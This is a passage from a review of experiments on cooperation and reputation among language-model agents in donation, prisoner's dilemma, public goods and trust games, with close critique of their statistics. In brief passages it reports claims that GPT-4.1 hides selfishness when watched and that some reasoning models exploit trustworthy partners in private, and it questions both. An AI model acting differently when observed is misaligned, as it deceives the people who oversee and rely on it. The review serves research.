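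But the argument against giving works only if players know which round is last. These agents knew the game would end, but they had no reason to think any particular round was the last, and they seem to have expected a long game. One tenth-generation Claude strategy changes its limits every 10 rounds, and another raises its gifts until round 15 and lowers them afterwards, although the game lasted only 12 rounds. Giving was therefore not a mistake on the information they had.

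The objection is stronger for survival. Every game did end after round 12, and the program chose the survivors by what they held then, whatever they had believed. In a population where everyone gives half, an agent that gave nothing in round 12 would double what it kept in the game where it donated last, and its average score would rise from 394 to about 499. Such an agent would certainly survive, and newcomers would read its advice. It wouldn't have to know why its strategy worked. Selection changed the behaviour of Pilgrim and colleagues' agents even though they had no memory and never learned how the market paid them.

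Over enough generations, selection could lead a population to stop giving in round 12, then in round 11, and so on back to the first round. Ten generations are probably too few for this, because a run produces only 66 strategies, 12 at the start and 54 from newcomers, and perhaps none of them singles out the last round. An experimenter could remove the problem by ending each game at random.

### How far the results reach

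Five runs per model are very few when runs of the same model differ so much. One run cost $10.21 with Claude, $6.90 with GPT-4o and $0.09 with Gemini. Fifty runs with each would have cost less than $900 in total, so cost hardly explains the small number. The comparison was also uneven, since a Gemini run cost less than a hundredth as much as a Claude run. The results apply to these three models and don't rank the companies that made them.

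The survival rule also discourages giving. A donor that gives up 1 unit provides a rival with 2, so it loses 3 units relative to that rival. Six of the 12 agents have to leave even if all of them have grown rich, and a rich population gains no advantage over a poor one in another run. An agent that cares most about finishing in the top half therefore has less reason to give than one that only wants as many units as possible. The instructions mention both goals. Vallinder suggested in the interview that future experiments could let whole groups compete, which might allow the more cooperative groups to spread.

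The published runs never mix models, although users of different models would meet in practice. In The Cognitive Revolution interview, Vallinder described one unpublished run that began with four agents of each model and added two newcomers of each in every later generation. Scores were only slightly higher than with GPT-4o alone, and they declined a little over time. He thought the GPT-4o agents had benefited from the others' generosity until the others gave less in response. He expected one or two GPT-4o agents to do badly in an established Claude population because it would stop giving to them, but he had not tested this.

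Different instructions might also have changed the outcome. Vallinder said that GPT-4o's agents cooperated when he explicitly told them to, but that hints about the future benefits of cooperation had surprisingly little effect. Giving every agent the same personality, chosen to favour cooperation, made GPT-4o's agents give much more. None of these changes made their gifts increase from one generation to the next. This suggests that instructions can raise or lower how much GPT-4o's agents give more easily than they can make giving grow over generations, as it did among Claude's agents, though Vallinder did not explore the alternatives systematically.

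### Attempts to repeat and extend the experiment

No one appears to have published a rerun of the experiment with models from 2025 or 2026. A programmer known as CakeCrusher released an independent version of the code, *cultural_evolution*, with charts from a single run at the original settings. One run can't confirm or contradict results that vary this much, and the code uses only OpenAI's interface, so it doesn't repeat the comparison between models.

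Other researchers have changed how a group passes on what it has learned. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), agents see how well others have done, propose rules for the group in ordinary language and vote on which to adopt, without any agents having to die out. The program shows the winning rule to everyone before they decide how to act and whom to punish. A good rule can reach the whole group at once in this design, whereas Vallinder and Hughes's newcomers had to put one together from six pieces of advice. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) extends a related line of evolutionary experiments to newer models from several companies.

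The 2024 ranking of the three models is unlikely to hold for their successors. Affonso (*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, 2026) tested 25 models in 38 games and found that cooperation fell from 50.3 to 1.5 percent among OpenAI's models over four model generations, but rose from 8.3 to 56.8 percent among Google's.

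## Single decisions with the partner's record and the audience varied

When agents play many rounds together, their own choices produce the records they read. An experimenter can instead write the record and ask an agent for a single decision. If the agent helps more often when its partner has helped five times than when its partner has refused five times, and the prompts are otherwise identical, the difference must come from the record. The experimenter can vary the audience in the same way, by saying in one prompt that later partners will see the agent's choice and in another that nobody will.

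### GPT-4 in the Swiss students' game

In an early study, *Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?*, Leng and Yuan (2023) had ten GPT-4 agents play Wedekind and Milinski's game for six rounds. A gift gave the recipient 4 francs. Across versions of the game, it cost the donor between 1 and 4 francs, and the agents started with 4, 7 or 13. Recipients with an image score of 0 received a gift about half the time, those with higher scores more often and those with lower scores less often. Cost also had a large effect, with donors giving more than 90 percent of the time when a gift cost 1 or 2 francs, about half the time at 3 francs, and rarely at 4.

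If Leng and Yuan's chart combines all the versions, it would show gifts rising with scores even if no agent looked at the scores. When a gift cost 4 francs, few agents gave, so scores were low and most recipients got nothing. When it cost 1 franc, scores and gifts were both high. The agents may still have been reading the scores, as the students did.

In a 2024 rewrite of the paper, Leng and Yuan tested eight models from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral, varying the partner's record. Each model saw another player help or harm a third party, then chose between two ways of dividing points between that player and itself. The division that was better for the other player never gave the model more points than the alternative. Leng and Yuan measured how much more often a model chose that division after seeing the player help than after seeing it harm. They report that most of the models responded in ways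 consistent with indirect reciprocity.

Their other tests of GPT-4 give a reason not to read too much into such a pattern. In one, an agent received points and could pass on a share, either to the player who had sent them or to a stranger. GPT-4 passed on about half in both cases. An agent that shares half of whatever it gets will seem to be returning a favour, even if it would have given a stranger just as much.

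### One thousand one-round games

Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) varied the partner's record and the audience in the same experiment, as part of *SODE* (Social Dynamics Evaluation), a set of tests of cooperation. Its reputation test uses a one-round prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing.

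The prompt lists the partner's recent moves and the resulting image score. In the paper's example, the partner cooperated three times, defected once and cooperated again, for a score of +3. In the public version, a notice then states that the agent's choice will be recorded and shown to future opponents, and that cooperating adds a point to the agent's own score while defecting subtracts one. The private version describes the choice as anonymous and unrecorded. Jung and colleagues wrote 1,000 such trials, spread about evenly over scores from −5 to +5 and split equally between public and private. Ten more trials used the private setting and gave no information about the partner.

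The agent earns 2 points less by cooperating than by defecting if the partner cooperates, and 1 point less if the partner defects. To maximize its points in this one round, it should therefore defect against every partner. Defecting gains the most against a partner who is likely to cooperate, so an agent maximizing only this round's points would have no reason to treat high-scoring partners better.

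Jung and colleagues tested five open-weight models. Three are reasoning models (Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Olmo-3-7B-Think), and two are instruction-tuned (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B). All five have between 7 and 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models of 2026.

### The reputation gradient and the observability effect

The reputation gradient measures how much agents' cooperation depends on their partners' scores. It is the cooperation rate with partners who score from +3 to +5 minus the rate with those who score from −5 to −3. An agent that cooperates with 81 of 100 high-scoring partners and 28 of 100 low-scoring ones has a gradient of 0.81 − 0.28 = 0.53. An agent that always or never cooperates has a gradient of 0.

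The observability effect is the cooperation rate in public minus the rate in private, pooled across all partner scores. An agent that cooperates in 58 of 100 public trials and 46 of 100 private ones has an effect of 0.12.

| Measure | Reasoning models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation gradient | 0.532 | 0.372 |
| Observability effect | 0.116 | 0.039 |
| Cooperation rate with no record shown | 0.600 | 0.200 |

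Both the reasoning models and the instruction-tuned models clearly responded to the partner's record. They responded much less to an audience, and the instruction-tuned models may not have responded to one at all. Jung and colleagues don't make clear whether each model answered all 1,000 trials or each group answered 1,000 in total. Chance could move the measured effect of an audience up or down by about 4 percentage points if each model answered 1,000, and by up to 6 if each group did. The reasoning models' effect of 11.6 points is larger than either margin, but the instruction-tuned models' effect of 3.9 points isn't clearly larger than even the smaller one.

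The last row of the table is less reliable than the other two because it comes from only ten trials, all with the same prompt.

The paper reports reputation results only as group averages, which can hide large differences between models. In another of SODE's tests, the models played 30 rounds against programs that were either generous or exploitative. Qwen cooperated 53 percentage points more with the generous programs than with the exploitative ones. For Olmo, also a reasoning model, the difference was only 2 points, less than Gemma's 7. If results varied as much in the reputation test, one or two models could account for most of the reasoning group's advantage.

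Comparing three models of one type with two of another cannot show what extended reasoning does, because the models also differ in size, maker and training data. A cleaner comparison would switch extended reasoning on and off in a single model, which Qwen3 allows.

### Rewarding a partner or predicting one

The recipient in a donation game makes no decision, so the donor can use the record only to judge how the recipient has behaved. In Jung and colleagues' study, the partner also chooses whether to cooperate or defect, and its record is the agent's best clue to that choice. An agent might cooperate with a +5 partner to reward it for treating others well, or because it expects the partner to cooperate and prefers to match its move. Both kinds of agent would have a positive reputation gradient, but only the first is practising indirect reciprocity.

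Leng and Yuan's 2024 test doesn't have this problem, because the player whose conduct the model had seen could not act again. Most models still treated helpful players better, so prediction is probably not the whole explanation, though the two papers tested different models. A good record also doesn't always help a partner. In the *CoopEval* games, Tewolde and colleagues found less cooperation with agents that had cooperated in the last round than with agents that had no history.

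Repeating SODE's test with the payoffs of a donation game would answer the question for its five models. The agent would decide whether to give, the partner would have no decision to make, and the rest of the prompt could stay the same.

### Why an agent might care about an audience that never arrives

The game ends after one round, so the future opponents mentioned in the public notice never appear, and the agent's score cannot affect its payoff. The increase in cooperation in public therefore came from a sentence in the prompt, not from any actual consequence.

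The agent may have taken the sentence literally and expected more games. Cooperating would then have been reasonable, because it leaves the agent's score 2 points higher than defecting would. Suppose future opponents responded to scores as the reasoning models did, with cooperation rising by 0.532 between an average score of −4 and an average of +4. Two extra points would then raise each opponent's chance of cooperating by about 13 percentage points. An opponent's cooperation adds 3 or 4 points to the agent's payoff, so the higher score would add roughly half a point per game. Cooperating now lowers the agent's payoff by 1 or 2 points, which it would recover in two to five games. But the prompt describes a single round and doesn't mention any further games for the agent.

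Alternatively, the models may have learned that one should behave better when watched. People often write about reputation in those terms, and a model trained on their writing could reproduce the pattern without calculating its payoffs. The ten trials with no record fit this explanation better. In 60 percent of them, the reasoning models cooperated with a stranger in private. Players who calculated their payoffs correctly would never have done so, because they had nothing to gain.

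The wording of the notices might also explain this result. In the public notice, cooperating earns +1 and defecting −1, while the private notice attaches no values to the two moves. A model might favour the option marked with a plus sign whether or not anyone is watching. Leng and Yuan cite Gui and Toubia's general warning that a change in a prompt can alter more than the experimenter intended.

The models' written reasoning might help to choose between these explanations, but the excerpts that Jung and colleagues publish come from the 30-round games. Separating the explanations would take a few more versions of the prompt:

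- If the agent expects to profit from its reputation, cooperation should rise with the number of later games that the prompt announces, and fall to the private level when it announces none.
- If the agent has learned to behave well when watched, it should also cooperate more in front of an observer who will never play.
- If the plus sign is responsible, adding the same scoring rule to the private notice should remove the difference.

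Jung and colleagues report one reputation gradient for the public and private settings together, but they could also use their existing trials to calculate it separately for each and test whether agents protect their own scores. Under the rule in the public notice, an agent loses a point for defecting against anybody, including a partner who always defects. An agent that protects its own score should therefore cooperate with bad partners more often in public than in private. This would make its reputation gradient smaller in public, unless cooperation with good partners rose just as much.

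### Audiences in games with a common pool

Other experiments have varied the audience in public goods games, in which players contribute to a pool that grows and is then shared equally. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025), which used a game whose later rounds were actually played, found that people contribute more when others can identify them than when they are anonymous.

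*Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) describes ten one-round games between four language-model agents, with contributions visible in five games and hidden in the rest. It tested whether visibility would raise the agents' contributions, as it had raised people's in an earlier experiment. With so few games per setting, the test could detect only a large difference. As in SODE, there was no later round in which an agent could benefit from a visible contribution.

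In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had ten agents play ten rounds together, so an agent's conduct could affect how others treated it later. In each round, agents decided what share of their tokens to contribute to a pool, which was tripled and divided equally, so an agent got back only 0.3 tokens for each one it contributed. Agents saw each other's contributions in the public setting, but only the group's average in the anonymous setting. Hu and colleagues ran 108 games with GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and in two-thirds of them they replaced one or two of the ten agents with programs that always contributed everything.

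Without these programs, contributions usually began at around 55 percent and then fell. Using a statistical model, Hu and colleagues estimate that the decline was about 3 percentage points per round and that making contributions public offset almost all of it. They attribute this to social pressure. But making contributions public also gives every agent more information about the others, and an agent that sees one player contribute everything may copy that player even if it has no concern for how it looks itself. To isolate that concern, an experimenter would have to show every agent the same information about the others and vary only whether the others can see its contributions.

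The same problem affects the paper's most striking claim, that GPT-4.1 behaves like a chameleon and hides its selfishness when others are watching. In most conditions, GPT-4.1's agents tended to contribute opportunistically. When contributions were public and two of the ten players always gave everything, the agents became more generous relative to what they expected others to give. The estimated shift was about 4 percentage points, and only six games tested GPT-4.1 under these conditions. The agents in these games could also see two individual players giving everything, whereas agents in the anonymous games saw only the average contribution. GPT-4.1 may have been following those players' example rather than hiding its selfishness.

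### Partners with a perfect score

Jung and colleagues found that cooperation generally rose with the partner's score, but in private the reasoning models sometimes defected more against partners with a score of +5 than against those with +4. They suggest that these models tend to exploit highly trustworthy partners when doing so doesn't affect their own reputation.

That would be an important finding, because partners with the best reputations would then be treated worst, but the evidence for it is thin. The 1,000 trials are spread over 11 scores and two settings, which leaves about 45 for each combination. Two groups of 45 can easily differ by 15 or 20 percentage points by chance. Even if all three reasoning models answered every trial, the margin would still be about 12 points. The chart also has 40 comparisons between neighbouring scores, so a few would probably show cooperation falling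 as the score rose, even if every model actually cooperated steadily more. Jung and colleagues found irregularities in the instruction-tuned models' results too, where private cooperation occasionally exceeded public cooperation, but they attributed these to a weak and unstable response to the audience.

The payoffs don't explain a sudden change at +5 either. If a partner cooperates with probability p, defecting earns the agent 1 + p points more than cooperating. Suppose a +4 partner cooperates 90 percent of the time and a +5 partner 95 percent. The gain from defecting then rises only from 1.90 to 1.95 points. An agent drawn by that gain should already defect more at +3 and +4, but cooperation generally rose with the score.

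The two kinds of partner differed in the length of their records as well as their scores. Each move counts as +1 or −1, so a score of +5 requires an odd number of moves and a score of +4 requires an even number. To test for exploitation, an experimenter could give every partner ten recorded moves, use scores up to +10, and run several hundred private trials at the top of the range.

### The reminder to think about the whole game

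In the 30-round games, the reasoning models often defected because their reasoning covered only one round at a time. In one published excerpt, Qwen defects in round 3 on the grounds that defecting earns more whatever the partner does. This reasoning would be correct in a one-round game, but it ignores how the partner may respond in the 27 rounds still to come.

Jung and colleagues therefore added a sentence to the prompt to remind the agent that the best choice for a single round may not produce the highest total over the whole game. They tried it with Qwen and Llama. The table shows how much more often each model cooperated with generous programs than with exploitative ones, and how much less often it cooperated after its partner had betrayed it than after both had cooperated.

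| Model | Generous minus exploitative | Fall after betrayal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no reminder | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| Qwen, reminder | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Llama, no reminder | −0.12 | −0.28 |
| Llama, reminder | −0.10 | −0.18 |

The reminder helped Qwen distinguish generous partners from exploitative ones, mainly because Qwen kept cooperating with the generous ones. It made almost no difference to how Qwen responded to betrayal. Llama, which cooperated more after a betrayal than after mutual cooperation, changed little. A summary table in the paper makes the reminder's effect look larger than it was, because it compares Qwen with the reminder to the average of all three reasoning models without it. The difference between generous and exploitative partners appears to grow from 0.29 to 0.80, but Qwen's own figure without the reminder was already 0.53.

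Jung and colleagues also tested the reminder in groups of five agents, where it raised Qwen's cooperation and delayed its first defections. These agents couldn't recognise anyone they had met in an earlier match, so reputations couldn't carry over between matches.

They report no results with the reminder in the reputation test. Their conclusion describes it as a reminder that "current actions influence future reputations", but the sentence they gave the models doesn't mention reputation. The experiments show that a hint about the whole game can make one small reasoning model more cooperative with a generous partner it keeps meeting, but not whether such a hint would make an agent more careful of its reputation with strangers. Adding the sentence to both the public and the private notices would test this. An agent that connects its record with later rewards should respond to the hint mainly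 when the notice is public, while an agent that treats it as general encouragement to cooperate should respond about equally in both cases.

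## Matches between different models under different rules

Most of the agents described so far played with copies of themselves or responded to records an experimenter had written. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde and colleagues had six different models play one another under several sets of rules, so their results show how reputation compares with other ways of making cooperation worthwhile.

### Six models and four dilemmas

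The models are Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, and two versions of Google's Gemini 3 Flash, one that reasons at length and one that answers directly. The prompt tells each agent to maximise its own points. It calls the actions A0, A1 and so on and avoids the games' usual names, which makes it harder for a model to repeat a textbook solution. The agents played four games:

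- The prisoner's dilemma is the one described earlier, in which cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the other player 2.
- In the public goods game, three players each decide whether to put 1 unit into a pool. The pool grows by half and all three share it equally, so a contributor gets back only 0.5 of its own unit.
- In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, each gets that many points. If not, both get the lower number, plus 2 for the player who named it and minus 2 for the other, so it pays to undercut a high number by one.
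- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest while the other decides whether to share the returns. Each gets 10 if both cooperate. If the second player keeps the returns, it gets 20 and the investor gets nothing. Without the investment, they get 4 each, or 6 for the first player and 2 for the second if the second shares anyway.

As a baseline, the models played each game once. Under repetition, the same players met repeatedly. Under reputation, partners changed every round, and the prompt listed the partner's last three rounds. A version with higher-order records also listed what the partner's earlier partners had done before those meetings, what their partners had done, and so on, within the same three rounds. Under mediation, players could let a mediator act for them. The mediator followed a published plan that depended on how many players delegated to it. Under contracts,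 players could agree in advance to pay one another amounts that depended on how each acted.

In the repetition and reputation games, the models were told in the prompt that each round had an 80 percent chance of being followed by another. The games always ran for 15 rounds, but Tewolde and colleagues weighted each round's payoffs by the probability that play would have reached it. They tested each combination of game, rules and models three times and collected more than 50,000 decisions.

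### What the score measures

Tewolde and colleagues compare the games by putting payoffs on a common scale, where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. In the prisoner's dilemma these payoffs are 1 and 2 points, so an average of 1.407 points becomes a score of 0.407. The table shows each game's average score over all six models, calculated from its published payoffs.

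| Rules | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust | All four games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One game, no further rules | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 |
| Reputation, first-order records | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 |
| Reputation, higher-order records | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 |
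| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 |

Because the score is a payoff, a model can raise it by exploiting others as well as by cooperating with them. In the prisoner's dilemma, a model scores 2p − a, where a is the share of rounds in which it cooperates and p is the share in which its partners do. GPT-4o had the highest score with first-order records, 0.578. It could have reached this by cooperating 58 percent of the time with partners that did the same, or by always defecting against partners that cooperated 29 percent of the time. Averaged over all players, p and a are equal, so the average score of 0.41 does mean that the agents cooperated about 41 percent of the time.

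The trust game's average measures only how often first players invested. Together, the two players get 20 points when the first invests and 8 when it doesn't, whether or not the second shares anything. An average of 0.67 therefore means that first players invested about two-thirds of the time.

### Reputation compared with the other rules

When they played only once, the newer models almost always defected. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in every game except public goods, where it defected about 80 percent of the time. Reputation improved on this baseline, but much less than the other rules did.

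In theory, full cooperation is possible both with a fixed partner and with changing ones, but the models did far better with a fixed partner. One likely reason is that two agents that cooperate with each other can keep doing so whatever happens in other pairs. When partners change, cooperative agents also meet defectors, and if they defect in response, that defection goes on their own records. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that a few uncooperative agents may be enough to spoil everyone's interactions.

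The comparison with mediation and contracts is less even because, before those games, each agent proposed a mediator or a contract and the players voted on the proposals, so a group could settle on a common plan. The reputation games had no such stage. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, cautions that the experiment compared particular implementations, and that reputation may have done badly partly because the agents had no way to agree on how to interpret records. He also suggests that contracts are easier to use. A contract changes the payoffs directly, whereas an agent that sees a record has to interpret it, predict what the partner will do and decide how to respond.

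Tewolde and colleagues also tested a stag hunt, in which cooperating is a player's best choice if the other player cooperates too. The models did well in this game even with changing partners. Out of a possible 5 points, they averaged 4.96 with first-order records and 4.89 with higher-order records, compared with 4.79 under repetition and 4.33 under contracts. The prompts contained the same kinds of records as in the dilemmas, so the format alone did not prevent cooperation. The models had difficulty when cooperating meant giving up points in the current round.

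In a further simulation, models that earned more became more common in the population. Average scores rose to 0.99 under repetition and to 1.00 under mediation and contracts. Tewolde and colleagues could not run this simulation for reputation, because it requires a payoff for every match-up of models, and under reputation an agent's payoff depends on its whole series of partners. Their results therefore can't show whether selection would make agents that rely on records more cooperative, as it may have done among Vallinder and Hughes's Claude agents.

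### No ranking of the models holds up

| Model | First-order records | Higher-order records |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 0.399 ± 0.117 | 0.315 ± 0.074 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.375 ± 0.164 | 0.273 ± 0.126 |
| GPT-4o | 0.344 ± 0.156 | 0.259 ± 0.158 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.325 ± 0.141 | 0.281 ± 0.110 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 0.284 ± 0.147 | 0.146 ± 0.115 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, direct | 0.200 ± 0.158 | 0.089 ± 0.061 |

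The errors in the table match the standard error across the four games. They are large mainly because some games are harder than others for every model, so comparing two models game by game is a fairer test. The widest gap is between Qwen and the direct version of Gemini. Qwen earned more than Gemini in three of the four games with first-order records and in all four with higher-order records, which is the table's strongest evidence for ranking one model above another.

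Even this gap did not hold when the settings changed. Tewolde and colleagues repeated the prisoner's dilemma with other history lengths and continuation probabilities, giving ten sets of results if the two kinds of record are counted separately. Five of the six models came first in at least one set. The direct version of Gemini came last with both kinds of record at the main settings, but first in three of the other eight sets. Claude, which was second in the table with first-order records, tied with the reasoning version of Gemini for last place when results were averaged over all ten sets.

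A low score can also be a sign of generosity. In the public goods game with higher-order records, the reasoning version of Gemini averaged 0.947 points, less than the 1 point it would have had if everyone had defected. That is possible only if it contributed more than twice as often as the players it met. In the opening round of this game and the traveler's dilemma, all the models except the two Gemini versions defected 50 to 100 percent of the time. The Gemini versions' low scores may be partly due to cooperating with models that defected.

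Neither version of the Gemini model, the one that reasons before answering or the one that answers directly, had a consistent advantage in the prisoner's dilemma. The direct version earned more in six of the ten sets of results, and the reasoning version earned more in the other four.

Tewolde and colleagues tested only one or two models per company, so their experiment can't separate a company's influence from that of the particular model. Affonso tested models from seven companies, mostly in games with a fixed partner, and found that the company was the best predictor of cooperation. Anthropic's four larger models all cooperated 69 to 72 percent of the time, although its two smaller Haiku models cooperated only about 40 percent of the time. But OpenAI's and Google's models changed so much from one generation to the next that the company alone is a poor predictor of how much they cooperate.

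Affonso's ten-round games also show how models behave in the last round, when cooperation can no longer bring a reward. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round 9 and never in round 10, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time in round 10. Gemini's sudden stop is what one would expect if it cooperated for the sake of later rounds. Claude may treat cooperation as worthwhile in itself, or it may not think through what the last round means. These games tested how models treat a partner they have already played with, so they don't show how models treat a stranger whose record they can see.

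*When Agents Lie* (2026) also compares models' payoffs, but in groups of identical agents, where no model can profit at another's expense. Claude Opus 4.6 earned the most in a public goods game and Llama-4-Maverick in a commons game, so the models' ranking changes with the game even when they don't play each other.

### What the agents did with a partner's record

The agents responded to bad records, defecting 80 to 100 percent of the time against partners that had defected in their last round. But they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with newcomers, which seems to contradict the results of Jung and colleagues.

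The contradiction is probably only apparent. All the agents started together, so only first-round partners had no history, and the comparison is between the first round and the rest of the game. By the later rounds, a partner that had just cooperated might have defected the round before, and the agent might already have lost points to a defector. Cooperation fell after the first round, but this doesn't show that agents penalized partners for cooperating. A fairer test would compare partners in the same round that had just cooperated with those that had just defected.

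Near-certain punishment of defectors can keep cooperation low. Suppose agents cooperate with 90 percent of the partners that cooperated in their last round and with 10 percent of those that defected. Cooperation then settles at 50 percent, however high it starts, because each defection makes the defector's next partner likely to defect too. If agents cooperate with only 80 percent of recent cooperators, cooperation settles at 33 percent.

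The way agents submitted their choices may have made this worse. Each agent gave a probability for every action, and the program used those probabilities to draw one action at random. An agent that gave cooperation a probability of 80 percent therefore defected one time in five, and its later partners saw the defection but not the probability. GPT-4o sometimes randomised deliberately, on the grounds that it should "stay unpredictable".

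An agent that follows the standing rule would forgive a partner for defecting against a known defector. Tewolde and colleagues classify partners only by their last action, so their figures don't show whether agents did this. The higher-order records include whom each partner had defected against, so the existing data could be sorted that way to find out.

Misread records can't explain all of the low scores. In the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, most of the models defected at high rates in the opening round, before there were any records to read. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen did so even when they knew they would keep the same partners.

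Tewolde and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 sort the agents' written reasoning into 15 kinds of justification. Under reputation, 58 percent of the explanations mentioned uncertainty about other players' intentions or strategies, a much higher share than under any other rules. Agents occasionally cited reciprocity under repetition but not under reputation. The most common reasons for cooperating were the agent's own payoff and the search for an equilibrium. This suggests that agents who cooperated under reputation did so because it might benefit them, and that records often left them unsure what a new partner would do.

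These labels are only rough evidence. The sample prompt for GPT-5.2 includes the rules and the agent's model and action, any of which could have influenced the label. GPT-5.2 also judged its own explanations, and a model's explanation may not reflect what determined its choice.

### Shorter histories and a less certain future

Tewolde and colleagues report the puzzling result that, in their additional prisoner's dilemma games, reputation seemed to work better when agents saw a shorter history and when another round was less likely. The table gives the average score for each setting.

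| Rounds of history | Chance of another round | First-order records | Higher-order records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 80% | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 70% | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 90% | 0.32 | 0.41 |

Theory gives no reason to expect more cooperation when the future matters less. The threat of punishment should also be enough to sustain cooperation in all of these settings, since a defector gains 1 point and stands to lose at least 1.44.

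The pattern is also less regular than it appears in the summary. Agents did no worse with four rounds of history than with three, and with higher-order records they did better at 90 percent than at 80. The main settings, three rounds and 80 percent, produced the lowest scores both with higher-order records and under repetition, although each lies in the middle of its range. If either setting had a steady effect, the lowest scores would be at one end of its range, so chance may account for much of the pattern.

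The clearest trend is that, with first-order records, the score falls from 0.54 to 0.41 to 0.32 as another round becomes more likely. Part of this fall may come from how Tewolde and colleagues calculate the score. They weight each round by the chance of reaching it, so the first three rounds make up about two-thirds of the score when the chance of another round is 70 percent, but only about 30 percent when it is 90 percent. Cooperation was higher at the start, so the score would fall across the three settings even if agents behaved identically in all of them. Publishing the cooperation rate for each round would show how much of the trend remains without this weighting.

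Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the effect of longer histories arises because models handle extensive information badly. They cite *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), in which seven open-weight models played four games of up to 500 rounds against copies of themselves. Cooperation fell in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game when agents could see more past rounds, up to 80. But most of that evidence concerns far longer histories. Going from two to three visible rounds in the prisoner's dilemma noticeably lowered cooperation in only one of the seven models, from 92 to 85 percent.

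### Why higher-order records might help in one experiment and hurt in another

In Tewolde and colleagues' experiment, higher-order records reduced the average score from 0.321 to 0.227, and scores fell in all four games and for all six models. In theory, though, second-order information should help because it makes justified punishment possible, and Vallinder and Hughes's 2024 agents did better with a chain of three past gifts than with only the recipient's last one.

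About 64 percent of the fall came from the trust game, where the share of first players who invested dropped from 67 to 43 percent. There was also a small but fairly clear decline in the public goods game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the five settings in the last table average 0.44 with either kind of record, so there is no longer any harm in that game once the additional games are included.

The two experiments also compared different things. Vallinder and Hughes's shortened record kept only one past action, while Tewolde and colleagues' first-order record already contains three of the partner's own rounds, enough to show whether the partner usually cooperates. Older gifts may have helped in the 2024 experiment because one action gives so little information. The 2024 benefit was also an increase in giving over several generations, which Tewolde and colleagues' experiment couldn't reproduce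 because it had no generations.

Longer prompts don't explain the harm well. In a two-player game with three rounds of history, a first-order record lists three matches per player and a higher-order record lists seven. These numbers are the same in both games, yet scores fell with the higher-order record by 36 percent in the trust game and 12 percent in the prisoner's dilemma. With four rounds of history, the records list 4 and 15 matches per player, and agents in the prisoner's dilemma scored about the same with both.

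The content of the additional lines may matter more than their number. Liu and colleagues tested this in a repeated trust game with 80 rounds of history. They kept the number of rounds in the prompt the same but replaced all except the last two with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested. This shows that a long history need not prevent cooperation, though the result doesn't carry over directly to strangers' records because the agents faced the same partner throughout.

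Higher-order records make an agent more likely to see at least one defection. If one action in five is a defection, a list of three two-player matches has about a 26 percent chance of containing no defections, compared with about 4 percent for a list of seven different matches. An agent that becomes cautious whenever it sees defection would then cooperate less, even if most of the defections had nothing to do with its partner.

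This could also explain why results worsened most in the trust game. A first player that considers only the current round does better by investing if it thinks the chance that the other player will share is above one-half, and signs of defection can push its estimate below that. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that considers only the current round defects whatever it expects the other player to do, so more signs of defection can't change its choice. Tewolde and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, first players would invest less after seeing defections by players their partner had met, even if the partner itself had always cooperated.

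Mixed populations are another possible cause. Vallinder and Hughes's agents were copies of one model, and newcomers learned from the same survivors, so the agents probably judged records in similar ways. Among six different models, one agent may excuse a defection that another punishes, so even a justified refusal risks punishment. An experimenter could test this by running the reputation games with copies of a single model and comparing the effect of higher-order records with their effect in the mixed group.

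The change in model generation probably isn't the whole explanation. GPT-4o, which Vallinder and Hughes also used, scored 0.085 lower with higher-order records, close to the average fall of 0.094. This evidence is weak because GPT-4o's score also depends on how the newer models treated it, and the 2024 benefit from longer records appeared in Claude and Gemini. A group of only 2024 models would be a better test.

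No one appears to have published a similar test with models newer than these six. Affonso's comparison includes Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but doesn't vary how much agents know about a stranger's earlier partners. A new experiment could show one group the actions of the partner's earlier partners and show another group the same number of lines about the actions of unrelated players. If agents use second-order information as theory recommends, only the first group should become better at telling a justified defection from an unjustified one.

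## How models judge the conduct of others

Whether an agent can safely refuse to help a cheat depends on what observers think of the refusal. When agents play, observers reveal this opinion only indirectly, by later helping or not helping the player who refused. Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) asked for the opinion directly in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*. They gave 21 language models thousands of short stories about one person helping or refusing to help another, and collected each model's verdicts. They then simulated a population of players who adopted those verdicts, to see how much helping would continue.

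### From stories to an assessment rule

A typical story has two people, say Wei and Alice. The model reads that it thought Alice was good, or bad, when it last saw her with someone else. Alice now asks Wei for help, Wei either helps her or doesn't, and the model has to answer whether Wei is "good" or "bad".

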